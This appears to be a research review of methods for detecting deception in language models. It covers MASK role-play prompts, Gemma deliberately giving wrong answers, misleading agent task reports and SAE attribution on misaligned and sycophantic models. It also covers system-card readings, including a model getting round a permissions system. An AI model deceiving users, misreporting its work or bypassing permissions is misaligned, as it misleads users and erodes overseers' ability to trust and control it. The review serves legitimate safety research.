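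A model's false statement may also be part of a role-play rather than an attempt to deceive. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a story, beginning "I snap to attention". MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so it is unclear whether the models treat the scenes as fiction when nobody asks.

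An apparent lie can also be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation suggests that the model did not mean to deceive the user, although it may just have been bad at deceiving.

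Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to this identity under questioning and gave it up only after strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. But telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity when it had been given the MASK prompts or told to "pretend" to be Qwen. Labelling its claim to be Qwen in the first case a lie, because it normally knows what it is, would probably be a mistake.

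The same inference problem underlies all these cases. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, we can usually guess what they want, such as food or safety, and infer their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and a chatbot does little except talk, so we have few actions to compare with its words.

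### Workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. The first, which Hollinsworth and colleagues use, is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Researchers then don't need to identify a motive, but they still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether lines spoken by a fictional character count.

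Researchers can also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But every deceptive example in the test then contains written evidence of deception, so a detector could succeed by recognising that text. It might miss deception by a future model that doesn't write down its plan.

Researchers can also train a belief into a model organism, but they then have to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models in seven existing families of organisms held their trained beliefs. To test their own organisms, they wrote questions that would reveal the belief indirectly. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believed the user was a woman used the feminine form of the verb. Their organisms based on Qwen 3.6 applied the trained gender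 in 78 per cent of such cases. This is better than relying on what the model admits, but Cooney and colleagues point out that it is circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already expose.

Studying agents at work avoids artificial scenarios and lets researchers compare what an agent says with what it did. But real situations also allow more innocent explanations for a misleading report. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, actions or result, regardless of intent. This criterion can be checked, but it cannot separate a strategic lie from a careless summary.

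The last workaround is to develop detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues argue that, even if this worked, nobody could show it without examples confidently identified as strategic deception, and that a company would want such evidence before delaying a release because of a detector. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, gives similar grounds for caution. It rates the evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible" and finds that no study adequately separates strategic reasoning from learned patterns.

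Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no label for each lie. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards bluffing, and one gets the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The game would have to vary, because in a game like Werewolf a detector could learn to recognise who is the werewolf instead of who is lying.

### What benign failures avoid and what they leave open

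Benign failures mostly avoid these labelling problems. An answer cut off by a token limit is incomplete whatever the model believed, and JSON that a parser rejects is invalid even in a role-play. Loops still have a mild form of the role-play problem, because someone has to decide whether the prompt asked for repetition. Researchers can also establish some of the causes by retraining the model or changing a setting, without attributing any belief to the model.

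Benign failures can serve as ground truth only because we can identify them without knowing the model's beliefs or motives. A perfect score on failures involving stop tokens and brackets would not show that a tool can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, or planned behaviour from an automatic response.

Success on benign failures also would not show that deception has a consistent internal signal to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack. An opponent can exploit the pattern, but the program may have no component that represents that attack, because its search produces each instance separately. Researchers have seen a modest version of this in Pythia, where different attention heads promote the same repeated text after different prompts.

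Researchers could test tools on something closer to a lie than a repetition loop is by letting an agent produce a truncated file or invalid JSON, then asking it whether the work is complete. The log would show whether the answer is true and whether the agent had seen the error message, which would be decent evidence of what the agent knew. It would still not establish intent.

### One attribution method on two unwanted behaviours

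Few studies have tried the same method on different kinds of bad output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did so with two OpenAI models in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). One model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

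They began with prompts to which a model sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. There were 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. For each SAE feature i and each token t of the prompt, they calculated

δ(i, t) = −(g(t) · d(i)) × ((a(t) − ā) · d(i)),

where a(t) is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d(i) is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so δ estimates how much less probable the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. They averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference, typically out of about two million.

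Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. The method therefore finds features that are already active before the model starts its answer and that favour the bad one. To use it on a loop that starts hundreds of tokens into an answer, researchers would have to treat the text just before the loop as part of the prompt.

The words closest to the top features for the first model included "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "satan". Dupre la Tour and Mossing then strengthened or suppressed each of the 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many changed the rate of bad answers more than random features typically did. For comparison, they did the same with 100 other features, those whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. Fewer of these had an effect that large, and their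 average effect was smaller. The same was true for the second model.

This is a very small transfer test, in which two selection methods ranked in the same order on two behaviours. That would happen half the time by chance, and neither behaviour is a benign generation failure. But the method only needs good and bad answers to the same prompt, and a model that sometimes loops can produce both. Researchers could repeat the comparison on loops to see whether attribution performs better again.

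The same feature ranked first for both models. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature tested. The researchers called it "provocative" because it was most active on heated political argument. They found the overlap surprising, but it has at least two possible explanations. Both behaviours may depend on a shared tendency towards extreme statements. Or strengthening the feature may produce such violent rhetoric that a grader would mark almost any answer as bad. The steering result would then be weak evidence of why the original answers went wrong. The high attribution score is separate evidence for the shared tendency, because it comes from unsteered answers, but it is only an estimate.

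*Qwen-Scope* comes closer to covering both benign failures and safety-relevant behaviour, since it uses one family of SAEs to reduce endless repetition and unwanted language switching and to classify toxic text. In one example, a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers suppressed a highly active feature for Chinese, and the answer stayed in English. The study shows that SAEs can be useful for all these purposes, but it does not rank them against the same rival tools on each one, so it cannot show that success on repetition predicts success on toxicity.

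### Activation readings in system cards

Developers already use these tools on questions that nobody can check. They publish system cards to report on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested, reasoning about the grader, and unexpressed negative emotions. Most of these passages include caveats about how far to trust the tools.

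*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and gradient attribution identified the features likely to matter. These labels need the same checks as "repetition", even though they are more alarming.

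In discussing what their null result means for such claims, Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, distinguish claims about what a model believed from claims about what it would have done otherwise. Recent cards have stated, for example, that a model viewed its way around a permissions system as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. CHIVE does not test whether a tool can detect such a belief, but it does test whether the tools help to predict that kind of change in behaviour, and they did not help.

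Investigators often read a model's activations after it has acted, when the activations might represent a deception already in the text. The same problem arises when they read a "Thai" feature after a stray Thai word has appeared, and in both cases it helps to take the reading earlier. A reading from before a deceptive act would be stronger evidence of a plan, although it would still not show that the plan caused the act.

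Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with an investigator who has only the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what the transcript already shows from what only the tool revealed. They still consider the tools valuable because no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states. They conclude that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on checkable cases. Where possible, investigators should test such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but a change that affects only the suspected cause is often hard to design.
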